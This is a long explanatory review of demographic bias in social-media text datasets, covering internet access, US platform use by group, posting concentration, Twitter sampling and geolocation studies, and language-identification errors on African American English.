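# Demographic bias in social-media text datasets: who is left out and what can be done

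## How a skewed sample of online text misleads

Demographic bias in a text dataset is a mismatch between the people who wrote the text and the people it is meant to represent. Much of the text that researchers study consists of public social-media posts and comments, which they can download cheaply and in bulk from platforms such as Reddit and Twitter (now X). Social scientists use these posts to estimate what a population thinks or how it talks. Engineers use them in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to build software that translates, detects abuse or answers questions. In both cases, the people who write the posts are rarely a cross-section of the target population, meaning the people a study draws conclusions about or a model should serve.

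Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, compare turning posts into data with running a survey. A survey team defines its population, finds a list that approximates it (a telephone directory, say), picks names from the list and asks questions. A researcher who works with online text uses posts that already exist instead of asking questions, and the platform takes the place of the list. The researcher queries the platform, often through an interface that the company provides for programs, and receives the posts that match a keyword, a location or a set of accounts. There are usually too many to read, so software cleans and labels them. A person's words can drop out at five points in this process, three of them before the researcher does anything.

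### Five points of loss

To post online, a person first needs an internet connection. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, it is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in the countryside, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

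Then the person has to join the platform that the researcher studies. Platforms attract different audiences, and those audiences change over the years. *Think before you collect* (2016), a guide to gathering social-media data, warns that researchers often don't know the make-up of a platform's users, and that without this information they can rarely generalize beyond those users. Platforms also include accounts that don't represent individuals, such as bots and businesses.

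Some account holders read but never write. Others hold back because they expect their opinion to be unpopular or worry about moderators or privacy. Sen and colleagues compare such people to survey respondents who refuse to answer, and point out that in practice nobody can distinguish their absence from that of people who never joined. Prolific writers cause the opposite problem, because in a plain count of posts, someone who writes a hundred times counts as a hundred people.

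Keyword searches can miss people who do post. In an example from *TED-On*, a researcher studying posts about the US president collects every post containing "Trump". The search brings in remarks about playing a trump card and misses posts that mention only "the president" or "Donald". If teenagers prefer some other name for him, the search unintentionally leaves them out. The researcher can delete the irrelevant posts later but can recover the missing ones only by collecting again. Searching by place also misses people, because it finds only those who disclose their location in a profile or through a geotag (a location attached to a post), and some groups disclose this less readily than others.

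Finally, researchers filter out automated accounts and text in the wrong language, often using language identification software, which guesses the language of a text. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) cites two studies in which such software had difficulty with African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. A filter meant to keep English text can therefore remove text written in AAE. Builders of language models also apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers meant to remove text unsuitable for training, and a rule that treats unfamiliar spelling as a defect would have the same effect.

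These losses produce under-representation, which means that a group's share of a dataset is smaller than its share of a stated comparison population. Any claim of under-representation has to name that population. On ITU's figures, low-income countries' share of the world's internet users is only about two-fifths of their share of the world's people (32 divided by 76 is 0.42). A dataset that exactly matched the world's internet users would therefore under-represent people in low-income countries relative to the world's population, but not relative to internet users.

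### The size of the error

Coverage bias is the error that arises when part of the target population has no chance of entering the sample and differs from the part that has. Under-representation concerns who is in the data; coverage bias concerns how far an answer is off, and for any quantity that one can average there is a short formula for it. Let c be the share of the population that the data cover. Then

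true mean = c × covered mean + (1 − c) × uncovered mean

A sample of covered people estimates the covered mean. Subtracting the true mean from it leaves

error = (1 − c) × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

which is the uncovered share times the difference between covered and uncovered people.

If three-quarters of people remained after each of the five points, about 24% would remain at the end, so this example assumes that 25% of people are covered. Suppose that 30% of the covered people use a certain word, compared with 20% of everyone else. The sample would give a figure of 30%, but the true figure is a quarter of 30% plus three-quarters of 20%, or 22.5%. The error is 7.5 percentage points, which is the 10-point difference between the groups multiplied by 0.75, the share of people not covered.

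The formula does not include the number of people in the sample. A random thousand of the covered people would give an answer near 30%, with a margin for chance of about 3 points either way. A random million would give the same wrong answer, with a margin of about a tenth of a point. A random sample of just 31 people from the *whole* population would also have a typical error of about 7.5 points, so for this question it would be roughly as accurate as a sample of a million covered users.

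Wider coverage does not always reduce the error. Suppose coverage in the same population rises from 25% to 75%, and the newcomers use the word as often as the people already covered, which means those still missing never use it. The uncovered share has fallen to a quarter, but the difference between covered and uncovered people has grown to 30 points, so the error is still 7.5 points. This is an extreme case, but the last people to come online, or to join a platform, may well be the ones least like everybody else.

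In practice, nobody has measured the mean for the people left out. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives a 2006 coverage rate of 76.2% for people in group quarters, such as college housing, in its main household survey, and adds only that estimates could be biased if the other 23.8% differ from the people interviewed. The bureau at least knows the rate, because it has independent population counts. Posts generally come without the writer's age, gender or education, and researchers must often infer these from other sources, as *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand dialect, acknowledges. Text gathered from a platform also fails the classical condition for avoiding the problem, which Bethlehem, a statistician at Statistics Netherlands, restates as a probability sample in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection greater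 than zero.

### From a skewed sample to a skewed model

The formula deals with averages, and a language model does something more complicated with its data, but Hovy and Spruit (2016) argued in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* that the same kind of skew harms it too. NLP had long worked on newspapers and novels, whose authors were remote from the results. Social media brought in living authors, whom the software might also be used to serve or judge. Hovy and Spruit argued that language always carries traces of who produced it, so every dataset has some demographic slant. Standard training methods treat all texts, including those the model will meet later, as independent draws from a single distribution. In their words, models "implicitly assume all language to be identical to the training sample", and so perform worse, or fail, on language from people unlike those in the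 sample.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the texts it receives. If one text in a hundred comes from a certain group, misreading that group adds little to the average, so where the group's usage conflicts with the majority's, the model tends to learn the majority's. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, give the example "That was a sick performance!", which a teenager would mean as praise and an octogenarian as disgust. Software trained on octogenarians' language will take the praise for disgust. They also report that many programs that label nouns and verbs learned from newspaper articles of the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by educated, middle-aged white men. These programs were markedly less accurate on the language of people under 35 and of ethnic minorities.

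A large modern model, with enough text and context, might learn both senses of "sick" and choose between them, which weakens the word "identical" in the 2016 argument. Scarcity would still be a problem, since the model needs enough teenage writing to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, and it links such gaps to the Western origin of most training data. This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't directly test it, because the questions test knowledge of a place rather than understanding of its speakers.

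Hovy and Spruit compared the situation with psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) had criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about people from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. These scientists often assumed, without saying so, that people vary little or that their participants were as typical as any. By Henrich and colleagues' count, 96% of participants in psychology research came from societies with 12% of the world's population, a figure that Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) repeat in *WEIRD ICWSM*.

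Social-media research appears to rely less on Western data than some related fields. Septiandri and colleagues examined 420 papers from ICWSM, a social-media research conference, and found that 37% used only Western data, compared with 76% at a leading conference on human–computer interaction and 84% at one on fairness in computing. Their method may explain part of the difference. When a paper did not report its users' countries, they used the platform's overall mix of countries, which they acknowledge can make the data appear less WEIRD than they are. Counting countries also does not show which groups of people within a country, such as Brazil or India, were posting.

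Hovy and Spruit named two kinds of harm, exclusion and overgeneralisation. Exclusion means that a system works worse, or not at all, for people whose language was scarce in its training data. They called this a side-effect of the data, and their remedies changed the data, for instance by discarding some text from the over-represented group. They traced overgeneralisation to modelling and illustrated it with software that guesses a user's attributes. A wrong guess may be merely funny, as when someone turning thirty gets an email congratulating them on retiring. But the same software could be used to guess religion or sexual orientation, and few people would accept the same rate of mistakes there. Hovy and Spruit suggested asking "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" and letting the program decline to answer when its confidence is low.

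Exclusion and overgeneralisation overlap, because a program that guesses age will presumably guess worst for the people missing from its training data. Later writers have also used "overgeneralisation" more broadly. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, treats harmful social stereotypes as over-generalisations of patterns in the pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a language model is first trained. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, one team reported "cultural overgeneralisation" in models. From here on, overgeneralisation means applying a pattern learned from some writers to others for whom it does not hold. Mistaking the teenager's praise for disgust is an example, and if such mistakes leave teenagers with a worse service, the result is exclusion.

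### Averages and the people inside them

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy turned these ideas into a framework for what they call predictive bias, which has two measurable signs. A model shows an error disparity when the distribution of its error sizes varies with an attribute of the people involved, such as age. It shows an outcome disparity when the distribution of its predictions for a group differs from the ideal one for the application. An example is image-captioning software that mentions women too often in pictures with ovens and men too often in pictures with snowboards.

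A high overall score can hide an error disparity. A system might be right 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 70% of the time for the remaining tenth. If everyone uses the system equally, its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but the smaller group has six times the error rate and experiences 40% of all the errors. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy also has little reason to improve the system for the smaller group, because one extra point of accuracy for the majority raises the average as much as nine extra points for the minority.

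If the test set contains nobody from the minority, the reported accuracy is 95% and does not reveal the failure. This can easily happen because developers usually test a model on a portion of the data that they set aside before training. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of software that detects abusive posts, describes this as the main method in that field and explains that it assumes training data, test data and future cases all come from the same distribution. People left out before the split are missing from both the training and test data. Users may not notice the failure either, because, as Hovy and Prabhumoye observe, someone who gets slightly worse output has nothing to compare it with. They recommend reporting performance separately for each group, which requires a test set with enough people from each.

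Shah and colleagues identify four origins of bias, one of which is a skewed sample. They call this selection bias and define it as a difference in some human attribute between the source population that supplied the training text and the target population. Label bias enters when annotators misjudge some writers, as when they mistook posts by Black authors for hate speech. Semantic bias occurs in the numerical representations of words that many systems reuse, which may associate "doctor" with "he". Overamplification arises during training. In one image collection, 58% of the captions that put a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time. A perfectly representative sample would remove selection bias but could leave the other three in place. Such a sample would also be hard to recognise, because nobody knows in advance every attribute that matters.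 Shah and colleagues suggest that even being left- or right-handed might matter.

### When the skew does no harm

On this account, whether a model or dataset is biased depends on its use. The same tagger may work well for financial journalists but badly for teenagers. Hovy and Prabhumoye consider the bias built into many datasets benign. One reason is that, by the coverage formula, the error is zero if covered and uncovered people do not differ on the thing measured, however many people are missing. This applies to one quantity at a time, since people offline might use a grammatical construction as often as people online but hold quite different political views.

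The other harmless case is a claim about only the platform itself. In a study of how Reddit users argue with one another, the target population is Reddit users, so leaving out people without an account does not bias the sample. Sen and colleagues make the same exception for studies of a platform. Limiting the claim this way removes the bias from who has internet access and who joins, and also from who stays silent if the claim concerns only those who post, but it does not remove errors in how posts are collected and filtered. A search that misses teenagers' name for the president misrepresents Reddit as well as the country.

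## Surveys of who uses the platforms and who posts

The most direct way to find out who uses a platform is to survey a sample of the whole population, including people who have never used it. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has done this in the United States for more than a decade. Its latest survey, which ran from January 30 to June 18, 2026, asked 5,511 adults whether they ever use each of a list of sites and apps.

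### Reaching people who are not online

Pew Research Center draws its sample from the Postal Service's list of addresses because people who rarely go online would rarely answer an online questionnaire, and the results would overstate the use of every platform. Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the survey firm SSRS wrote to 19,860 randomly chosen addresses, enclosing $2 and asking the adult with the next birthday to answer online or by phone. SSRS later sent a paper questionnaire and another $5 to households that had not responded. Nearly half of the completed surveys (2,694) came back on paper. Pew then weighted the answers to match official figures on age, gender, education, race and several other attributes. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports the previous edition, which used the same design with 5,022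 adults.

Every occupied residential address had some chance of selection, so the design nearly meets the classical condition that platform data fail. But only 30% of eligible households responded in 2026, and weighting corrects for the other 70% only as far as they resemble respondents with the same measured attributes. The survey leaves out children, and its population figures exclude people in institutions such as prisons. SSRS offered it only in English and Spanish, and Gottfried and Park warn that the estimates for Asian adults represent English speakers only. Someone who speaks only Vietnamese is missing from the survey and probably from any dataset of English posts, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

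### Use by age, gender, race and education

Researchers have mined X and Reddit more than other platforms. The table gives the percentage of US adults in each group who told Pew Research Center in 2026 that they ever use these two platforms and three others.

| Group | X | Reddit | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 25 | 70 | 51 | 37 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 40 | 69 | 79 | 65 |
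| Ages 30–49 | 20 | 35 | 78 | 64 | 45 |
| Ages 50–64 | 17 | 18 | 71 | 41 | 31 |
| Ages 65+ | 7 | 6 | 59 | 21 | 11 |
| Men | 23 | 27 | 63 | 45 | 31 |
| Women | 14 | 23 | 77 | 56 | 43 |
| White | 16 | 25 | 71 | 46 | 30 |
| Black | 25 | 26 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 19 | 70 | 60 | 53 |
| Asian | 27 | 43 | 70 | 69 | 37 |
| High school or less | 14 | 12 | 67 | 42 | 43 |
| Some college | 20 | 27 | 74 | 52 | 42 |
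| College degree | 22 | 36 | 70 | 59 | 28 |

Dividing a group's rate of use by the rate for all adults gives the ratio of its share of the platform's adult users to its share of the adult population. For people aged 65 and over on Reddit, the ratio is 6% divided by 25%, or 0.24, so their share of adult Reddit users is about a quarter of their share of US adults. Facebook comes closest to a cross-section of US adults; no group in the table has a ratio under 0.84.

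Black and Hispanic adults in the US use X at higher rates than White adults, and the ratio for Black adults is about 1.4. If a collection of American tweets contains few Black or Hispanic writers, low use of the platform by those groups is therefore not the explanation. Daily use follows the same order. In a separate survey of 5,123 adults in early 2025, Gottfried and Park found that 13% of Black adults, 12% of Hispanic adults and 9% of White adults visited X daily. A rough calculation from Pew's published margins of error puts the uncertainty on each gap at a little over 3 points, so the Black–White difference is borderline and the Hispanic–White difference could be chance. It is safer to conclude only that Black and Hispanic adults use X at least as often as White adults.

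Reddit use instead varies with education, with college graduates three times as likely to use it as people who stopped at high school. Use also rises with income, from 16% of adults in households earning under $30,000 to 36% in those earning $100,000 or more. Black and White adults use Reddit at nearly equal rates, while Hispanic adults use it less and Asian adults much more. The published tables break down use by one attribute at a time, so they do not show how many Black adults without a degree use Reddit, a group whose language researchers may most want to find.

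A shortage of Black writers in a US dataset therefore cannot be explained by their absence from the platform alone. If every adult user of X wrote the same amount, Black Americans would supply more of the text than their share of the population. If a dataset drawn from X's current American users has less, the loss must have occurred when people chose whether to post or when researchers searched for, located and filtered the posts. On Reddit, much of the loss of people without a college education occurs earlier, because they are less likely to use the site.

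Judging a dataset by a survey of a platform's users requires a survey from the same period as the posts, because a platform's audience can change quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used Twitter, counting people who lean towards each party. By 2025 the figures were 19% for Democrats and 24% for Republicans, and in 2026 they were almost equal. A researcher who used the 2026 figures to assess tweets from 2015 would be describing a different group of users.

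### From users to writers

People who say they "ever use" a platform may visit it rarely. Of the X users whom Gottfried and Park asked about frequency, 48% visited at least once a day and 29% visited every few weeks or less. Daily visitors are also more disproportionately male than X users as a whole. Men were about 1.6 times as likely as women to use X at all in the 2026 survey, and 2.5 times as likely to visit daily in the 2025 frequency survey (15% against 6%). Part of the gap between these ratios may come from comparing surveys a year apart.

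Pew asked how often people "visit or use" a platform, so people who only read and people who post often could both answer "several times a day." Finding out who writes requires counting posts.

Mocanu, Baronchelli and colleagues (2012), in *The Twitter of Babel*, collected 380 million tweets with GPS coordinates, sent by 6 million users between October 2010 and May 2012. The number of tweets per user per day varied by almost four orders of magnitude, and the distribution had much the same shape in every country and language they compared. Users averaged about 63 tweets each over the 19 months, so an account that sent 100 a day throughout would have contributed as much text as about 900 average users.

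To keep prolific accounts from dominating the results, Mocanu and colleagues gave each user a total weight of one, divided among the languages that person used. Someone with 90 tweets in Spanish and 10 in English counted as nine-tenths of a Spanish user and one-tenth of an English one. This works for counting users, but it helps less with training a language model, because giving users equal shares of the text would mean discarding most of what the prolific accounts wrote. No weighting can add people who wrote nothing. The study's data come from people who shared their exact location, and do not establish how concentrated posting is on X or Reddit today.

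### Who joins which discussion

Who posts also depends on the topic. Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* describes a model by Neeti Pokhriyal, Soroush Vosoughi and Benjamin Valentino that tries to measure this. They define participation bias as the difference between the people who discuss a topic and the people who use the platform. This bias could exist even if everyone had an account.

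Posts rarely include the writer's gender or party, so the model combines them with representative opinion surveys on the same topic. It uses both to estimate the demographic make-up of the people who could have produced the discussion, then compares that estimate with the known make-up of the platform's users.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such an inference can work. Suppose surveys find that 60% of women and 40% of men favour a law, but only 45% of the people posting about it do. If the women and men who post have the same views on the law as women and men in general, one-quarter of the posters must be women, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%. If half the platform's users are women, women are heavily under-represented in this discussion.

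The researchers applied their model to gun control, using Twitter posts and polls by organisations including NPR and Marist. According to their Pew data, Twitter then had equal numbers of men and women and leaned Democratic. The model estimated that men and Republicans were posting more about gun control than those figures would suggest. The discussion's party skew was therefore the opposite of the platform's, and correcting only for Twitter's known Democratic lean would have increased the error.

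The simplified version, at least, assumes that posters think like the rest of their group, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that equal numbers of men and women post, but that the men who post are unusually hostile to the law and only 30% of them favour it. Overall support is again 45%. The calculation would underestimate the share of women, when the real cause was that the men who posted were unrepresentative of men in general. Pokhriyal also acknowledges that the model works only where survey data exist, so it offers little help with topics that researchers study through social media because no poll covers them.

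Even a claim only about what Twitter users think of the law is open to participation bias, because Twitter users include people who didn't post about the law.

### The two billion people offline

In the United States, lack of internet access explains little of the skew. Only 4% of adults in Pew's 2025 survey did not use the internet, while about four-fifths did not use X. Worldwide, about 24% of people are offline, and they are concentrated in particular places.

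Internet use is 42% in Africa and between 87% and 93% in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet countries), according to Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026), a Russian news report that took the latest ITU figures from the Daily Mail. The nearest figures for the remaining regions are a year older. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reported 77% for Asia-Pacific and 70% for the Arab states.

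The figure for Africa in that edition was 36%, but ITU revises its past estimates as new data arrive, so the six-point difference does not measure a year's growth. Between the two editions, the share for low-income countries rose from 23% to 32%, while the share for high-income countries fell from 94% to 93%. That fall probably does not mean that people in high-income countries stopped using the internet. Small differences between editions are better read as a sign of how uncertain the estimates are.

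Women make up somewhat more than half of those offline, and rural people are twice as likely to be offline as people in towns and cities. ITU estimates that 86% of people aged 15 to 24 are online in 2026, compared with 74% of everyone else. The gap between the sexes is wider in Africa, where 31% of women and 40% of men were online in 2025, according to ITU figures reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*.

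Although 24% of the world's population is offline, only 3% lives outside the range of a 3G or newer mobile network, so at least seven-eighths of the people offline have coverage. Cost keeps many of them from using it. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide. A lack of phones and skills also keeps people offline. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

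GSMA, the mobile industry's association, found the same gap in Africa using a different measure. Mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. ITU's figure is higher, perhaps partly because it includes people who share a phone or use a fixed connection. People who borrow a relative's phone count as internet users but seem less likely to keep an account on X and write there regularly. If so, Africa's share of the world's internet users overstates its share of potential writers.

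### Which countries and languages fill a platform

A country's people may be online without using the platforms that researchers study. Mocanu and colleagues found users in 191 countries, with more users per inhabitant in richer countries. Income was only part of the explanation, since the Netherlands had 6.34 users per thousand people and France, also a rich country, had 0.85.

English had by far the most users on Twitter. Spanish came second with about a sixth as many, followed by Malay and Indonesian. Indonesia ranked only 30th in users per inhabitant, but its languages ranked high because its population is large. Dutch came eighth despite its small population of speakers, because so many of them used Twitter. Standard Chinese, which has more speakers than any other language, was scarce because Twitter was unavailable in China. This ranking is more than fourteen years old and covers only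 tweets with GPS coordinates, sent from smartphones when far fewer people owned one. The current mix of languages on X or Reddit may be very different.

The findings about individual cities and regions have probably aged better. In Montreal, the census found 3.1 times as many people speaking French at home as English, but Twitter had 2.4 times as many users of English as of French. In Catalonia, 15.2% of users tweeted in English, although almost no residents gave it as their habitual language. Tourists explain some of this. Mocanu and colleagues also suggest that bilingual people choose the more widespread language to reach a larger audience.

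A survey of platform use does not measure which language or dialect people choose to post in. It would count a French speaker in Montreal who posts only in English as a user, but a dataset drawn from the platform would contain none of that person's French. The same may be true of a Black American who speaks African American English (AAE) at home and writes something closer to standard English on X. Pew's figures show that many Black Americans use X, but not how much AAE they write there.

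## Comparisons of ways to collect posts

Several teams collected text from one platform in two or more ways and compared the results to measure what is lost when researchers search for and filter posts. Nearly all of them used Twitter, which gave researchers free data until 2023. Twitter has changed since these studies, so the reasons for the gaps they found matter more today than the exact percentages.

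### Limited feeds and the full record

For years, researchers usually collected posts through Twitter's Streaming API, a free interface that delivered new posts matching a search. When the matching posts exceeded 1% of all tweets at that moment, Twitter delivered only some of them and did not explain how it chose. Most researchers could not afford the complete feed, known as the Firehose.

*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the results of the same search for posts about Syria on Twitter's free stream and on the Firehose, its full feed of public tweets, over 28 days from December 14, 2011. The free stream delivered 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. The free stream's daily coverage averaged 43.5% and fell when the number of matching tweets rose.

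A random 43.5% would have been enough for most purposes. To test whether the free stream behaved like a random sample, Morstatter and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the Firehose, each with as many tweets as the free stream delivered that day. The random samples ranked the ten most common hashtags in nearly the right order, while the free stream's ranking was unreliable and in some cases closer to the reverse. On four of the five days tested, the random samples also represented the topics under discussion significantly better. Since the samples were the same size, the free stream's errors came from how Twitter chose the tweets rather than how few it delivered.

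The search included a box of coordinates around Syria. Outside that box, the free stream had 39% of the Firehose's 2,720 tweets with coordinates. Morstatter and colleagues judged the two distributions by continent to be similar, but by their counts the stream delivered 48% of the North American tweets and only 21% of the African ones (33 of 156). A random 39% sample would have included about 61. A few prolific accounts or one busy day could have produced the shortfall, so it is only a hint that a capped feed may lose a larger share of tweets from some regions than from others.

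Few researchers could afford to repeat this check. In *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) tested a free substitute, another Twitter feed that delivered 1% of all tweets and accepted no search terms. They compared four hours of its posts containing "syria" with the complete feed and found that it behaved much like a true random sample. They then used it to check the Streaming API. They resampled the 1% feed 100 times to estimate how much each hashtag's hourly trend varied by chance, and flagged any hour in which the Streaming API's trend fell more than three standard deviations away. On August 5, 2013, the Streaming API understated one surge in the hashtag "#believemovie" and overstated several later ones.

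This test works badly for small communities because uncommon hashtags often did not appear in the random feed at all during a given hour, which left nothing to compare. Morstatter and colleagues reply that a search for something uncommon would rarely reach the 1% cap. Their argument applies to a search for only a small group's hashtags, but a much larger search that includes those hashtags could still reach the cap.

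Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023), in *Just Another Day on Twitter*, avoided sampling by recording a complete day. Twitter's academic interface did not accept a search for all tweets, so they searched for tweets in any of its 74 language categories that did not contain a long random string, which no tweet would contain. They ran a separate search for each second of the 24 hours from 15:00 UTC on September 20, 2022, waiting until ten minutes after the tweets appeared. They collected 374,937,971 tweets from 40,199,195 accounts, missing those that users or Twitter had removed in the first ten minutes. Other researchers have since used this dataset to test hate-speech detectors on an ordinary day's posts.

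Even a collection of every tweet from one day omits most Twitter users. Pfeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of 396.5 million monthly users, so only about one in ten posted that day. Half of the tweets were retweets, and only 21% were original posts rather than retweets, replies or quotations. About a fifth of the accounts scored above 0.5 on a test for automated behaviour.

Their figures on prolific accounts need caution. They report that fewer than 100 accounts sent about 1% of the tweets, or 3.5 million. Those accounts would have had to average more than 35,000 tweets in a day, but the daily limit given elsewhere in the paper works out at 2,400. Accounts overall averaged nine tweets each, yet by the paper's count more than 95% sent only one or two, so a small minority surely wrote much of the text, though how small is uncertain.

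### Coordinates, place tags and profile locations

Researchers who study how language varies by region need to know where writers are. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) compared two ways of locating Twitter users, using tweets from the ten largest US metropolitan areas between February 2014 and January 2015. The first used GPS coordinates, which only 1.24% of messages had. The second used the location that users typed in their profiles, if it was in a standard form such as "Chicago" or "Chicago, IL". They drew 2,500 users per metropolitan area by each method, so the two samples had the same mix of cities.

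Comparing Twitter users' first names with US birth records gave estimates of their age and gender. Users who shared their coordinates had an estimated average age of 36.2 and were 51.5% female, compared with 38.4 and 49.3% for users who listed a location in their profile. The ages are unreliable because the method assumes that Twitter users have the same age distribution as everyone else with their name, including young children and the very old. The age difference between the groups is more reliable, and is due to there being more teenagers and people in their early twenties among the users who shared coordinates. Users who shared coordinates also posted more.

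The language of the two samples also differed. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found the 25 most distinctive words for each metropolitan area and picked out the non-standard ones, including regional words such as "hella" and "yinz". These occurred at a rate of 3.9 per 10,000 words in the sample with coordinates and 2.6 in the sample located by profile, so a linguist relying on coordinates would have found local slang to be 50% more common. Names of local places, teams and people showed no significant difference. The profile method misses people who write their city as "Pixburgh" or "ATL", and they may well use the most slang, so neither sample is a benchmark for the other.

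Pavalanathan and Eisenstein resampled the tweets with coordinates so that each county's share of the sample matched its share of the population. Before resampling, about 14% of users in New York would have had to move to another county for the sample to match the census. Resampling barely changed the estimated average age (from 36.17 to 36.25) or share of women (from 51.5% to 51.3%), and a pilot comparison found few differences in language. The new sample had the right proportion of people from each county, but it still included only people who share their coordinates.

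Coordinates also record where people tweet, which may not be where they live. Manhattan had too many users for its population and Brooklyn had too few, perhaps because people were tweeting from work or while out for the evening.

The comparison covered only large metropolitan areas, so it provides little evidence about rural ones. *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (Mourad, Scholer and colleagues, 2019) summarises two studies that included rural areas. Hecht and Stephens (2014) found that location data from Twitter, Flickr and Foursquare all over-represented urban areas. Johnson and colleagues (2017) tested software that guesses users' locations, which could be used for the 99% of tweets without coordinates, and found it significantly less accurate for rural areas. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that such software was also less accurate for women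 and younger people.

In south-west Britain, Arthur and Williams (2017), in *Scaling laws in geo-located Twitter data*, compared coordinates with place tags, which are named areas that Twitter attached to the posts of people who had turned on its location service. They divided the region into a grid and fitted the equation

users per km² = B × (residents per km²)^β

If β is 1, the number of users per resident is the same everywhere. If β is 1.2, a district with ten times the population density of another has about 16 times the density of users. For place-tagged tweets, β was significantly above 1, and the number of tweets per user also rose with the density of users. For tweets with coordinates, β was consistent with 1.

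The tweets with coordinates thus looked like the fairer sample of urban and rural areas, but they contained little conversation, which makes them a poor source for studying how people talk to each other. Six automated accounts, including weather stations, had sent 901,121 of these 2.5 million tweets. After Arthur and Williams removed those, 61% of the rest were Instagram posts that people had shared on Twitter. Only 5.5% were replies or quotations, compared with 51% of place-tagged tweets.

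### Finding African American English

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, created the best-known collection of tweets resembling AAE by matching tweet coordinates to census data. Of the 16 billion tweets in their 2013 archive, 90 million had coordinates in a US census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the racial make-up of the places the user had tweeted from.

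Neighbourhood alone would be a crude guide, since people of any race may live there or pass through. Blodgett and colleagues therefore had a program learn four vocabularies at once, one for each of four census categories: African-American, white, Hispanic and Asian. The program assigned every word in every tweet to one vocabulary, with a probability proportional to

(how typical the word is of vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10π_k) / (n + 10)

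Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them the program has assigned to vocabulary k, and π_k is group k's share of the user's neighbourhoods. Suppose the neighbourhoods are half African-American and the tweet has nine other words. The second factor is (9 + 5)/19, or 0.74, if all nine are assigned to the African-American vocabulary, and 0.26 if none are. A tweet's wording can therefore outweigh its location. The program repeated the assignment 300 times over the whole collection, and the vocabularies gradually became more distinct.

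Blodgett and colleagues then kept users who drew at least 80% of their words from the African-American vocabulary and less than 5% from the Hispanic and Asian ones combined. This gave 830,000 tweets, which they call AA-aligned. The same rule for the white vocabulary gave 7.3 million white-aligned tweets. They checked the results against what linguists already knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African-American vocabulary as in the others. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" of "I be tripping", were 9 to 14 times as frequent in AA-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

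These checks support the claim that the collection contains AAE, but not that it represents AAE speakers or Black Twitter users. It leaves out people who did not share coordinates and Black users who wrote mostly in standard English, and it includes anyone else whose words fit the pattern. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which reuses the collection, repeats the warning that the labels describe language, not the author's race.

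The second study also shows how much a cut-off matters. It allowed up to 10% of a user's words to come from the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies instead of 5%. The AA-aligned set grew by a third, to 1.1 million tweets, while the white-aligned set doubled to 14.5 million. If the procedures were otherwise the same, this seemingly minor change raised the number of white-aligned tweets per AA-aligned tweet from about 9 to 13.

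### English that software does not recognise

To measure how much AAE an English-only filter removes, Blodgett and colleagues tested *langid.py*, a popular free language identification program, on their two sets. It classified 13.2% of AA-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones. Twitter's own language labels showed a similar gap, at 8.4% and 5.9%, or 24.4% and 17.6% if tweets without a label are counted as rejected. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language.

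AA-aligned tweets tend to be shorter, and the language of short texts is harder to identify, so length might have explained the gap. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested this by comparing tweets of similar length. They ran four language identifiers on 2,500 tweets from each set in each of four length ranges. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each identifier correctly labelled as English in the shortest and longest ranges.

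| Identifier | AA-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AA-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter's own labels | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

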